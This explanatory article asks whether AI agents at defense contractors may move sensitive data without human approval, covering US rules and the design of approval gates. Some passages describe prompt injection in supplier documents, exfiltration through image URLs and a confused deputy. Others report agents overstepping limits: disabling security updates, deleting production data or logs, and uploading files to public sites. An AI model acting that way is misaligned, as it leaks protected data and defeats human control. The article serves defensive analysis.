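# Should AI agents at defense contractors move data without human approval?

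## AI agents, data transfers and the information defense contractors hold

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling software tools, with little or no human direction between steps. Defense contractors, the private companies that supply the US military with everything from weapon systems to maintenance, are starting to let agents copy, send, upload and commit files. There are roughly 200,000 of these companies, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Many keep sensitive government information on their own computers. The dispute is over whether an agent may move that information without a person's approval.

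"Transfer" here means any action that puts data somewhere new or gives someone new access to it. Copying a file counts, and so does changing a folder's sharing settings, even though no file moves.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, tells organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Sending out weapon drawings would be hard to describe as low-risk or non-sensitive. But the agencies also observe that agents increasingly operate in the defense sector, and most of their advice is about how to run them.

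### How an agent acts

A language model only produces text. To let it act, a developer gives it a list of tools (search a folder, copy a file, send an email) and describes the inputs each one takes. *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, explains that the model then outputs a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. Ordinary software runs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and sends the full conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model outputs a final answer instead of another request.

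An AI model can request an action but never executes it itself. An approval gate is software that holds the requested action until a person allows or refuses it. Because the model relies on other software to act, nothing it writes can bypass a well-built gate.

A contractor's software can hold an AI agent's tool call for human approval only if that software runs the tool. Anthropic runs web search, web page fetching and some code execution on its own servers. A single request can set off several searches in a row, and the contractor's software is normally notified only after they finish, so an approval step in that software cannot hold them. The contractor's simplest remedy is to leave such tools switched off.

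Because the loop returns each result to the model, the contents of every file an agent reads travel to the machine that runs the model. If that machine is inside the contractor's enclave (a separated part of a network that holds protected information), the contents stay in the enclave. But if the machine belongs to an outside provider, reading a file transfers its contents to that provider, even before the agent sends anything.

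To open a file server or a mailbox, an AI agent must log in with an account's credentials: the engineer's own, those of a service account that several programs share, or those of an account that belongs to the agent alone. The file server checks the account but not the reason for the request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent a distinct identity with its own cryptographic keys and only the permissions its tasks require, a restriction known as least privilege. They warn in particular about the "confused deputy", where someone with few permissions gets a trusted agent with many to do what that person could not do directly. The action then appears in the logs as a legitimate one by a legitimate agent, which delays detection.

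Some systems check an agent's permissions only once, at startup, so a subcontractor whose approval lapsed at noon could still be receiving files at one o'clock.

### Reading, writing and transferring

Read permission lets an agent open data, write permission lets it create, change or delete data, and transfer permission lets it send data to a new place or a new reader. An agent with write permission can do serious damage without disclosing anything. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs software patches and has write access to the whole file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting the record of what crossed the network boundary.

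The three permissions (read, write and transfer) are separate on paper but overlap in practice. An agent that may only write files can still transfer data if it may write to a folder that synchronizes with a partner company. An agent that may only read files can transfer data if it can also reach the internet.

In the second case, suppose an agent has no "send" or "upload" tool but can load images from the web. A web address can carry text, so the agent can request an image from an address that encodes the dimensions in a drawing. Whoever owns the server at that address then has the dimensions, even if no image exists there. Simon Willison, a software developer who has collected dozens of demonstrated attacks of this type on commercial products, points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that any tool able to make a web request can leak data this way, and so can a link if a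 user clicks it. An approval gate that covered only the tools labeled "send" and "upload" would miss all of these routes.

### What contractors hold, and where

Most of the material at issue is controlled unclassified information, or CUI. The official definition, as given by GAO, covers information that the government, or a company acting on its behalf, creates or possesses, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to handle with safeguarding or dissemination controls. Safeguarding controls govern how a company stores the information, and dissemination controls govern who may have it. A transfer can therefore follow the storage rules and still send the information to someone who isn't allowed to have it. The definition excludes classified information and a company's own information that neither came from the government nor was made for it. The category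 below CUI, federal contract information, covers non-public material that the government provides, or a contractor generates, under a contract.

Export-controlled technical data is the information needed to design, make, repair or modify a controlled item such as a weapon component, typically drawings, specifications and process instructions. US export law restricts which people and countries may receive it, and showing a drawing to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export. A drawing is often both export-controlled and CUI, so a subcontractor with a secure network may still not be legally allowed to receive it.

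Classified information comes in three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to how much damage its disclosure could do to national security. A reader must have a clearance at the right level and a need to know the particular material.

The Defense Department runs separate networks for information of different sensitivity. NIPRNet carries unclassified traffic, including controlled unclassified information (CUI), and connects to the public internet through controlled gateways. SIPRNet carries information up to Secret, and JWICS carries Top Secret material and sensitive intelligence; both are separated from the public internet. Contractors commonly hold CUI on company networks or in rented cloud services, where an agent is most likely to have access to both protected files and the internet.

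The publicly known uses in classified work have been narrower. While the Pentagon was phasing out Claude after a dispute with Anthropic, former Pentagon official Lauren Kahn described the model's role in such work in *Scientific American*'s *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* She said it was more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent, present only in tightly controlled places and unable to set off effects in the real world. Her description covers one model at one time, and the Pentagon had already signed a deal to bring in OpenAI's models.

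### Which transfers can be undone

Transferring data creates a copy and gives someone the chance to read it. If someone reads the copy before it is deleted, the disclosure cannot be undone.

The least serious transfer is a copy from one project folder to another within an enclave. An administrator can delete the copy, and access logs will usually show whether anyone opened it before then. Backups may hold the file for a while longer, but for practical purposes the transfer can be undone, provided the people who could reach the new folder were entitled to the contents.

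A code commit adds files to a repository, the shared store where programmers keep their work and its history. If an engineer commits a file of CUI by mistake and deletes it the next day, the file remains in the repository's history and in every copy that colleagues downloaded in between. Removing it means rewriting the history and tracking down those copies. A company can do that with an internal repository, but if the repository is public, the company should assume that strangers have the file.

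A contractor loses control of a file once it goes to an approved subcontractor. The contractor can ask the subcontractor to delete the file and confirm the deletion in writing, and an ongoing business relationship gives the subcontractor a reason to comply. But this remedy depends on the subcontractor's honesty and record-keeping, and its staff may already have read the file.

A contractor mostly lacks even that leverage when data is uploaded to an outside service, such as a public file-sharing site. The service may keep backups or store data in another country. The contractor has little way to check what a "delete" button did, so it should treat the upload as permanent.

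Moves between classification levels are at the top of the scale, and their direction matters. Copying an unclassified file to a Secret network exposes it only to people with clearances, though moving it back requires a review. If Secret material is moved to an unclassified network, that is a spill. Staff must isolate and clean every machine the file touched, and the information stays classified no matter how many people have seen it.

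Data moves lawfully between security levels through a cross domain solution, a controlled interface between networks at different levels. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Cross-Domain Solutions 101* distinguishes diodes, which pass data one way only, from guards, which pass it both ways and can handle several types of data. The National Security Agency's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* oversees this equipment across the US government. The official definition, in the glossary entry *cross domain solution* from NIST, the US standards institute, covers interfaces that transfer information "manually and/or automatically". Automatic transfer is therefore not new, even at the most sensitive boundary, but an agent adds a language model that chooses what to submit.

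The ranking is rough, since a commit to a public repository is plainly worse than a file sent to the wrong approved supplier, but it shows the limits of reversibility, a common safeguard. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list reversibility after the task among the controls that people should have over agents. It works well for a bad patch but is largely unavailable once a drawing has been disclosed, so any protection has to come before the transfer.

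### Prompt injection and overreach

Prompt injection is text, placed in material an agent reads, that steers the agent away from its user's instructions. Willison, who coined the term, attributes the problem to language models taking in the user's request, web pages and emails as one sequence of text. The model cannot reliably tell which parts it should obey, so an outsider who can get text in front of the agent, which may only take an email, can try to give it instructions. At a contractor, the text could be in a supplier's quotation, as a request in white type for the contents of a neighboring folder.

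An agent can overreach without an attacker's involvement, usually because going beyond its assigned task helps to finish it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximize a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they cause reboots. In a notice about a later incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) added that ambiguous instructions and poorly enforced boundaries make such shortcuts more likely. Explicit prohibitions do not always prevent them. *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, relays a company founder's account of an agent that deleted production data while trying to fix a problem, despite instructions not to run destructive commands. In a data transfer, an agent might find that the approved portal rejects a large file, and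 complete the task by putting the file on a public sharing site and emailing the recipient the link.

Screening incoming documents for hidden instructions may stop an injection, but it won't help with the agent with the oversized file. Giving agents narrow permissions helps against both problems.

### An example: the drawing package

In a hypothetical case, a contractor makes a surveillance pod for aircraft, and its subcontractor, a machine shop, makes the bracket that holds the pod's sensor. The shop is approved to receive CUI drawings for the bracket but may not receive technical data about the sensor. An engineer asks an agent to assemble the bracket drawings and send them to the shop.

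The agent searches the drawing store, finds twelve files, copies them to a staging folder, compresses them and uploads the package to the two companies' shared portal. Eleven of the drawings are fine to share. Another engineer made the twelfth two years earlier by tracing the sensor's outline and internal mounting points from a restricted 3D model, then saved it as a flat drawing in the bracket folder. It has the same CUI marking as the rest and an ordinary file name. Its restricted source would appear only in its lineage, the record of which sources a file was built from, and only if somebody recorded the link to the 3D model.

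Up to the upload, the contractor could reverse every step by emptying a folder. After it, the shop has sensor data.

The agent did what the engineer asked, with a file that looked right. Nobody attacked it, and it did not exceed its task. Injection or overreach could produce the same disclosure. One of the documents could contain a hidden instruction to include the sensor folder, or the agent might find that the twelfth drawing refers to a missing model and fetch it. But the case without either is a harder test, because there is no strange behavior for anyone to notice.

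There are three main positions on how to prevent such a transfer. The first is that a person should approve every transfer. The second is that agents may transfer data on their own as long as they stay within preset limits on which files may go to which recipients. The third is that the system should be designed to keep restricted data and outside connections out of the agent's reach, so that safety does not depend on anyone judging each transfer correctly.

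## What contracts and security rules already require

For most controlled unclassified information, US contractors must authorize transfers but can do so in advance through a software setting. Few rules require a person to review each transfer. The exceptions cover information going to the public, exports that need a government license, and files leaving a classified system. Allied cyber agencies also advise keeping agents to low-risk tasks, but their advice is not binding.

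### Authorization under NIST SP 800-171

The main standard is NIST Special Publication 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements for companies that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI) on their own systems. It is binding only through contracts. NIST issued Revision 3 in 2024, but contractors must still follow Revision 2. The regulation behind the Pentagon's certification program, reproduced in eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), specifies Revision 2. A proposed government-wide rule on CUI is moving toward Revision 3, according to *CMMC Updates* (2026) from NCMBC, a North Carolina center that helps companies win military work. The rule on data flows is worded almost identically in Revision 3, so the change would matter little here.

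Requirement 3.1.1 limits system access to authorized users, devices and "processes acting on behalf of authorized users". An AI agent is such a process. NIST's commentary, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-171 v2*, groups users and the processes acting for them as "subjects", whose access to files and devices the contractor must control. The contractor therefore has to know which agents are running and for whom. If an engineer installs an agent on a work laptop to sort email and tells nobody, the company has a compliance problem under 3.1.1 even if the agent hasn't sent anything. The requirement is harder to apply to an agent that runs overnight under a shared service account, because it isn't obvious which authorized user the agent acts for unless the contractor has named an owner for it.

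Requirement 3.1.2, as the University of Hawaii lists it, limits access to the transactions and functions that authorized users may carry out. An engineer who may not upload files to a partner's portal cannot get around the restriction by asking an agent to do it. But 3.1.2 does not require the contractor to give the agent fewer permissions than the engineer has.

The requirement that bears most directly on transfers is 3.1.3: "Control the flow of CUI in accordance with approved authorizations." SP 800-171A, NIST's companion document on assessment, suggests that a person need not approve each transfer. To pass, a contractor must define its data-flow policies, define the mechanisms that enforce them, identify the permitted sources and destinations, define the authorizations, and enforce them. A portal rule that lets files from the bracket folder go to the machine shop can meet all five conditions.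 A person approves the rule once, and software applies it to every file afterward. An approval gate would also be acceptable, and the contractor can choose between the two.

NIST SP 800-53, the larger catalog of controls for federal systems from which 800-171 derives, includes an optional control, AC-4(9), for enforcing human review of information flows that the organization selects. NIST left that control out of 800-171, which is fairly strong evidence that 3.1.3 doesn't implicitly require human review.

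In the hypothetical drawing package, the flow from the bracket folder to the shop was authorized, and the twelfth drawing was in that folder with an ordinary CUI marking. A contractor could show an assessor a sensible, properly enforced policy under 3.1.3 and still have sent sensor data to a company that is not allowed to hold it. Other rules determine whether a particular recipient may have a particular file. The federal regulation on CUI, 32 CFR part 2002, ties sharing to a "lawful government purpose" and to any dissemination limits on the information.

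Requirement 3.1.5 of NIST SP 800-171 calls for least privilege. An agent that logs in with the engineer's credentials can reach everything the engineer can, including the sensor models, which it doesn't need to assemble bracket drawings. Giving the agent its own account with access to one folder is much easier to defend. The contractor still has to judge how narrow the access should be, since 800-171 has no special threshold for agents.

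Under 3.1.20, a contractor must verify and control or limit its connections to external systems. These include any model that runs on an outside provider's machines and any website the agent can load. When it configures the agent, the contractor must decide which of these systems the agent may reach, but it need not decide again for each request.

Requirement 3.1.22, on publicly accessible systems, comes closest to requiring a check on each transfer. The assessment document calls for the contractor to identify who may post to such systems and to have a process for reviewing content before it is posted. It doesn't explicitly require a person to do the review, but a company that let an agent commit code to a public repository without any review would struggle to show compliance.

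Under audit requirements 3.3.1 and 3.3.2, the contractor must keep logs good enough for an investigation and be able to trace each user's actions to that user. If an agent uses an engineer's login, the log will show her making transfers she never saw. If it uses a shared service account, the transfers may not be traceable to anyone. Giving the agent its own identity and recording whose request it was carrying out fixes both problems. The log must show who is answerable for a transfer, but that person need not have approved it beforehand.

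Freestone (2026), in *CMMC Assessment Pause Leaves Defense Contractors Facing a New Risk*, argues that compliance programs were built to govern people's access to CUI and that most were never extended to agents. He is chief strategy officer at Kiteworks, which sells software for controlling sensitive data. His claim is too strong as a description of the requirements, because 3.1.1 names processes alongside users. He may well be right about what companies have set up, but he gives no count of contractors whose agents fall outside their controls.

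His own company, Kiteworks, relies on the same phrase. Its *CMMC 2.0 and AI Agents* reads "processes acting on behalf of authorized users" as covering agents, and claims that assessors will not accept network sandboxing or AI safety filters as evidence of authorized access or audit logging. A sandbox won't produce a full audit trail, but the Department of Defense's *CMMC Assessment Guide* allows contractors to meet different objectives through documentation, computer configuration, network configuration or training. Blocking an agent's outside connections is a network configuration, so it would be odd if it didn't count at all under 3.1.3.

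### Cloud services and incident reports under DFARS 252.204-7012

The Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS) is the Pentagon's addition to the government's purchasing rules. Its contract clause 252.204-7012 makes 800-171 binding on defense contractors. The clause protects "covered defense information", roughly the CUI that a company receives or produces for a defense contract. Contractors must include the clause in their contracts with subcontractors that handle such information.

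A contractor that uses an outside cloud provider to store, process or transmit covered defense information must ensure that the provider meets security requirements equivalent to the Moderate baseline of FedRAMP, the government's security program for cloud services. The provider must also support the clause's incident-reporting duties. If an agent's model runs in a provider's cloud, that cloud processes covered defense information as soon as the agent opens a drawing that contains it, so the provider has to qualify before then. Requiring human approval only for uploads comes too late, and a transfer to an unqualified service is a violation even if an engineer approves it.

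The government enforces the cloud condition. In November 2026 the contractors ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, which penalizes companies that knowingly make false claims for government money. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the Justice Department alleged that from February 2023 to October 2024 the companies kept engineering and manufacturing documents with a cloud provider without ensuring that it met the FedRAMP Moderate equivalent. The department identified no specific breach, and the settlement is not a court finding. The allegations also covered missing security plans and inaccurate self-assessments, so it is unclear how much of the sum relates to the cloud. The same issue would arise if a contractor used an AI service to store such documents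 without ensuring that it met the same standard.

The clause also requires contractors to report cyber incidents within 72 hours of discovering them. Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026) lists this duty among those still in full force. An agent's misdirected upload could be reportable even with no attacker involved, because the clause defines a compromise to include unintentional disclosure to unauthorized persons and the copying of information to unauthorized media. In the drawing example, nobody notices anything wrong, so the 72 hours might not start until months later, if at all. After discovering the disclosure, the contractor must preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days. It will have much less to preserve if it deletes its agents' conversation records after a week.

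Neither the cloud condition nor the reporting duty requires anyone to approve a transfer. Another clause, DFARS 252.204-7000, comes much closer to doing so. In contracts that include it, the contractor may not release unclassified information about the contract outside its own organization without the contracting officer's prior written approval, unless the information is already public or comes from fundamental research. The request must identify the specific information, the medium and the purpose. The Pentagon uses this clause where a contract involves information unsuitable for public release. Companies mostly encounter it when they want to publish a paper or a press release, but its wording covers more than publication. An agent working under such a contract can send out what the officer has approved, but neither the agent nor the contractor's engineers can give that approval.

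### CMMC and the suspended outside assessments

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification program, or CMMC, checks whether contractors do what their contracts already require. The Pentagon created it after its inspector general found in 2019 that companies were not consistently protecting CUI, as GAO recounts. The program has three levels:

| Level | Information | Security requirements | Who assesses, as designed |
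|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110, from SP 800-171 | The company or, for defense-related CUI, an accredited outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | Critical CUI | The same 110 plus 24 more | A Pentagon assessment center, every three years |

CMMC covers contractors' own unclassified systems and excludes federal systems that contractors run for the government. A company can have a single enclave assessed instead of its whole network. Under the assessment guide, a contractor that misses one objective fails the whole requirement. For instance, a contractor with good data flow rules would fail the enforcement objective of requirement 3.1.3 if its agent could bypass them.

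The Pentagon began with self-assessments on November 10, 2025. Phase 2, due a year later, would have made outside certification a condition of award for many contracts involving CUI. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) confirms Freestone's report that the Pentagon suspended this phase. The department, which is using an older name alongside "Defense Department", suspended Phase 2 on July 13, 2026, with immediate effect, and set up a task force to review the program.

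Freestone describes the event correctly but attributes it to a shortage of assessors. The announcement instead cites compliance costs and paperwork, which it claims were driving innovative companies out of defense work. A shortage was a real concern, and GAO had criticized the Pentagon in March for having no documented plan in case private assessors could not meet demand. Cost estimates vary because they cover different things. GAO reports official estimates of $4,042 to $117,768 for an assessment, depending on its type. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, told a House subcommittee that he was quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, an outside assessment and any necessary fixes, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

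During the suspension, program offices may require only self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2 and must remove outside certification requirements from open solicitations, according to National Law Review's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II Implementation* (2026). The 110 requirements and the DFARS clause stay in force. Companies are supposed to assess themselves by the same criteria an outside assessor would use, and the Pentagon can still conduct selected assessments.

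The suspension was still in place in late November. A September 3 memo directed contracting officers to remove third-party requirements. That month the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said her staff were reviewing more than 1,100 industry responses, over half of which favored the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). By late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). At the House hearing on November 18, witnesses were still discussing what the Pentagon might do with the pause.

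A contractor therefore mostly decides for itself whether its agents' transfers follow "approved authorizations". The main check on a generous self-assessment is the False Claims Act. Freestone cites the law firm Mayer Brown's count of 15 settled cybersecurity cases between October 2021 and March 2026. That is a small number for roughly 200,000 contractors, though a settlement like ILC's could ruin a machine shop.

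Large contractors may prove stricter than the government. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) summarizes a summer 2026 survey of contractors by Redspin, a company whose staff include CMMC assessors. The survey found that 78.2% were already certified at Level 2 or still working toward certification, and only 10.6% of subcontractors said that the larger companies above them had paused their CMMC demands. Redspin has an obvious interest in the certification business, but a prime contractor can require outside certification in a subcontract, and it could also require human approval of agents' transfers.

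The November hearing also exposed a weakness in any rule that depends on authorization. Witnesses complained that the government and prime contractors mark CUI inconsistently, which leads companies to lock down whole data packages when only part of the contents needs protection. Allison Giddens, co-owner of a precision manufacturer in Georgia, said she is often told to share only what a supplier needs, but engineering drawings "can't be neatly separated or redacted" without losing details the supplier must have. A portal rule based on markings can't correct a wrong one, and a human approver who relies on the same marking is not obviously more likely to catch the error unless that person knows the part.

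### Section 1513 and security rules for AI

Congress has ordered security rules specifically for AI, but they may not cover the agents discussed here. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 directs the Pentagon to develop a security framework for AI and write it into DFARS and CMMC. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) lists the risks the framework must address, which include tampering, poisoned training data and the accidental exposure of sensitive data through errors in configuration or access controls. That last risk could include exposure by an agent with too much access.

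The framework is narrower than the list of risks suggests. It covers AI that the Pentagon acquires, including components such as source code and model weights, and it binds companies that contract to develop, deploy, store or host that AI. An agent that a contractor builds for the Air Force is plainly covered, but a commercial agent that the same contractor buys to assemble its own drawing packages probably isn't, at least on the law firm's description. Only the general rules would then apply, and they cover agents only as processes acting on behalf of users.

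Section 1513 sets no deadline for putting the framework into effect. It required a plan with milestones and a status report to Congress by June 16, 2026. Four weeks later, the Pentagon suspended the next phase of CMMC, one of two routes by which the framework is meant to reach contractors. The announcement did not mention AI. Even without the suspension, binding text would be unlikely to come soon. Congress called for what became CMMC in the fiscal 2020 act, and the first phase began almost six years later.

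### Export-controlled technical data

Export law is stricter than the CUI rules because whether a transfer is legal depends on who receives the data. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military items, and the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover items with both civilian and military uses. Under ITAR, a company needs a license, another form of approval, or a valid exemption before it lets a foreign person have technical data, even in the United States.

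A government official authorizes the release of data by granting a license, which names the parties and the data and can cover many transfers over several years. No general rule requires a person to approve each file sent within those terms.

ITAR reserves one job for a human, the "empowered official" who signs the company's license applications. This official must be a US person directly employed by the company, understand the export rules, and have independent authority to question a proposed export and refuse to sign without reprisal. An agent can't meet that definition, but it could draft the application and send the files once the license is issued. Many companies have their export staff review individual shipments of data anyway, usually as a precaution or because a particular license requires it.

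Since 2020, under both sets of regulations, sending unclassified technical data has not counted as an export if the data stays encrypted from the sender to the intended recipient and meets conditions on the encryption and on where the data is stored. This helps companies that keep drawings in the cloud, but it does little for an agent whose model runs on an outside provider's machines, because the model has to work on the unencrypted data. If a foreign national on the provider's staff then opened a log containing that data, the contractor could be responsible for an unlicensed export.

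In the drawing example, an entirely American-owned machine shop may employ a machinist who is a foreign national. If the twelfth drawing contains controlled sensor data and he looks at it, the contractor may have exported the data without a license. Civil penalties under these regulations do not depend on intent, so it would not help the contractor much that the engineer's request was correct and the file the agent chose looked like the right one.

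### Classified systems

Contractors with classified work follow 32 CFR part 117, the rule that contains the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual. It defines need to know as a determination by an authorized holder of the information. An agent has no clearance and probably cannot be an authorized holder, so a person has to decide who may receive the material. But that person can approve a whole project team in advance, and an agent could in principle then move files among the team's members inside the system.

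The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees most cleared contractors, authorizes each classified system based on a security plan, and the contractor must run the system as the plan describes. A company therefore could not add an agent that can read and move files through a routine software update.

Human review is most firmly established for transfers from a classified system to one with a lower classification level. The Pentagon's implementation guide for special access programs, which protect especially sensitive classified work, assigns transfers between systems to "data transfer agents", who are people trained and formally appointed for the job. Other classified contractor systems generally follow similar procedures, set out in their approved security plans. Under these procedures, someone who knows the subject checks the file, including hidden text and metadata,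 for classified content before it leaves.

The rule has an exception for cross domain guards, which can pass files to a lower network automatically if officials have approved their filters for that kind of file. NIST's commentary on AC-4(9) describes human review as an addition to automated filtering, or as a substitute when a fully automated decision isn't possible. A fixed-format position report can go through a guard because software can check every field against a list of permitted values. A person usually has to look at an engineering drawing because it has no such list.

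## The case for human approval of every transfer

Few rules require a contractor to have a person check each transfer, so supporters of this have to argue for it on its merits. Their first argument is that a drawing an agent wrongly sends can't be taken back, whereas one a reviewer wrongly holds back delays the machine shop by an afternoon.

Human review can be worth its cost even if agents rarely make mistakes. Suppose, using invented figures, that one transfer in 10,000 is bad, a bad transfer does $1 million of damage, and a reviewer catches half of the bad ones. Review then prevents an average of $50 of damage per transfer, which justifies spending $20 of somebody's time. If the reviewer catches only one bad transfer in ten, the benefit falls to $10 and the review costs more than it saves, so the case depends heavily on the measured performance of approvers.

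The other worry is that a hidden instruction in a supplier's quotation can steer the agent. Felipe Fernandez, chief technology officer at the security company Fortinet Federal, told a Washington conference in October that "you can't expect the model to protect itself", as MeriTalk (2026) reports. He wants controls outside the model. A human approver is one such control, and can refuse a strange request without knowing what caused it. But the hidden instruction can also shape the agent's description of the package, so the approver needs to see the actual files.

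### What the allied agencies want approved

The closest thing to official support is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, allied guidance that CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, announced on May 1. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organizations to prevent agents from carrying out "high impact actions or outputs without prior human approval". They recommend human review or approval wherever an error would have serious consequences, such as system resets, network egress (data leaving the network) and deletion of critical records. They also recommend quarantining requests to delete logs until a person approves them. They say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary.

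The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never giving them "broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems".

This still falls well short of approval for every transfer. Network egress includes an upload to the machine shop, an email to a supplier or a commit to a public repository. A copy between two folders in the enclave, a commit to an internal repository or a change to a folder's sharing settings needs approval only if the operator classifies it as high impact. The agencies leave that classification to a risk assessment based on impact, likelihood and reversibility. They also recommend "graduated autonomy", in which agents gain independence as experience with them grows, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent rule that a person approves everything.

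The wording may be too broad in one respect. The agencies don't define "network egress", and taken literally it includes every web page an agent loads and every call to a model on an outside server, which a person could hardly approve one by one.

The guidance isn't binding, but Crowell & Moring think it may well influence the security requirements the Pentagon is preparing for the AI it buys.

### Keeping agents out altogether

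Someone who takes "non-sensitive tasks" literally would keep the agent out of the drawing store entirely rather than put an approval gate on it. The agencies' reasoning partly supports this stricter view, since they want organizations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. A gate on uploads also can't protect data that an agent has already sent to an outside provider's model by reading it.

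Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Agriculture Department, comes close to this view. He said at the October conference that he "would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles" because today's models aren't mature enough. But he made an exception for agencies with good risk management and a well-defended network, and he included his own.

The Pentagon is starting a pilot that uses AI in its classification processes, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). Outdated procedures have caused "dysfunction", according to a memo. Managing classification is a different job from sending files to a supplier, so the pilot is little evidence of whether agents can be trusted with transfers. It does suggest that a contractor that keeps AI away from sensitive material will be out of step with its main customer.

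Keeping agents out of the most sensitive programs seems reasonable as an interim rule. Many contractors will let agents into other programs, and they will have to decide whether a person should approve outgoing data.

Ajay Phogat, senior advisor to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection, gave the firmest answer at the conference: "[The] human has always to be in the loop". He also stressed keeping personal and law enforcement information from leaving agency networks through AI. It isn't clear that he meant approval before every action, since officials often use "in the loop" for looser oversight and MeriTalk summarizes his position as saying that people must remain involved. His agency is also civilian. Rojas doubted that agencies could keep a person involved at every step, given cutbacks and limited contract support, and preferred to let the tools do the work and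 report back.

### Who answers for a release

Someone has to answer for a release of government information. Existing rules give the most important decisions to people: a contracting officer, a company's empowered official, an authorized holder of classified material. A company can retrain an employee or take away her access, and an investigator can ask her why she sent the file, but none of that works on an agent.

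Supporters of approval want the person who answers for a transfer to have looked at the file, partly because someone who expects to answer for a file has a reason to open it first. An opponent will reply that the manager who set the transfer rule can answer for everything the agent sends under it. That is formally true, and NIST SP 800-171 allows it. But suppose she authorized the flow from the bracket folder to the shop in March, and the agent sends the sensor drawing in November. She never considered that drawing, and the engineer who asked for the package never opened it. The company can name someone to blame even though nobody decided whether the drawing should be sent.

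The problem is worse when several agents share a task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that fragmented logs and opaque reasoning then make it hard to work out which agent caused an error. They recommend that organizations assign responsibility clearly, which a contractor could do without having a person approve each transfer.

Some federal agencies haven't assigned it. In April 2026 Booz Allen (2026), a large government contractor, and the research firm Market Connections surveyed 105 federal decision-makers and influencers in IT and cybersecurity. One question was who would have primary accountability if an AI agent caused a security incident or operational failure. Booz Allen's *AI is Now the Central Challenge of Federal Cybersecurity* (2026) gives the answers:

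| Who is accountable | Share |
|---|---|
| The owner of the business or mission process | 26% |
| The IT organization | 22% |
| Unclear, an unresolved gap | 22% |
| A dedicated AI governance function | 21% |
| A cybersecurity or risk function | 10% |

Two agencies can each have a clear answer and give different ones, so the spread of answers isn't necessarily the sign of limited consensus that Booz Allen takes it to be. The 22% who called accountability unclear are better evidence of a problem, but they were only about 23 people, all answering for agencies rather than contractors. Booz Allen also sells cybersecurity products to federal and defense customers, so it has a commercial interest in concern about the problem. Even a much larger percentage would mainly be a reason to name an owner for each agent.

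The Pentagon already requires human approval for some AI-assisted software work. Under its instruction on software development, in force since September 8, a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to a security-critical or safety-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction also treats AI-generated code as unverified and keeps developers fully accountable for code that AI writes or changes. A defender of approval gates could fairly argue that sending out a weapon drawing deserves no less scrutiny.

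### How an approval gate works

When the agent requests an upload, the gate saves the complete request and suspends the task. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for connecting agents to company software, saves the tool's name, its inputs, the people and objects those inputs refer to, and a risk assessment. The gate sends this record to a designated approver, and the agent can do other work while it waits. If the approver agrees, the software runs the saved request, so the agent cannot change it after approval. If the approver refuses, the agent receives the reasons and can pass them on.

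The approver has to see what the action would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working on users' files, and in 31 of them the approval prompt was uninformative. Such prompts show a command but not its effect on files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but whoever approves it authorizes any code inside the script. For a transfer, the prompt should show the files' contents in readable form, along with the recipient's actual name and account.

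Someone with authority over the information should decide whether to transfer it, and an approval gate can check that the reviewer has that authority. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which each gate specifies what authority reviewers need, what evidence they must see, and whether they may approve, edit or reject.

Approval covers only the exact action shown. The software computes the approved package's hash, a short code that changes if any of the contents change, and compares it with the hash of the outgoing package. A mismatch voids the approval. *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, part of the European rules on electronic payments, similarly requires that the payer be aware of the amount and the payee, and that changing either one invalidate the authentication code.

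An approval gate doesn't work if the agent can reach the portal by itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore let only the gate's software hold the credential for the final action. They point out that coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor typically run commands in a terminal with access to the user's credentials, which leaves a way around the gate. If a contractor only adds an approval screen to such a tool, the screen does little to prevent unapproved transfers.

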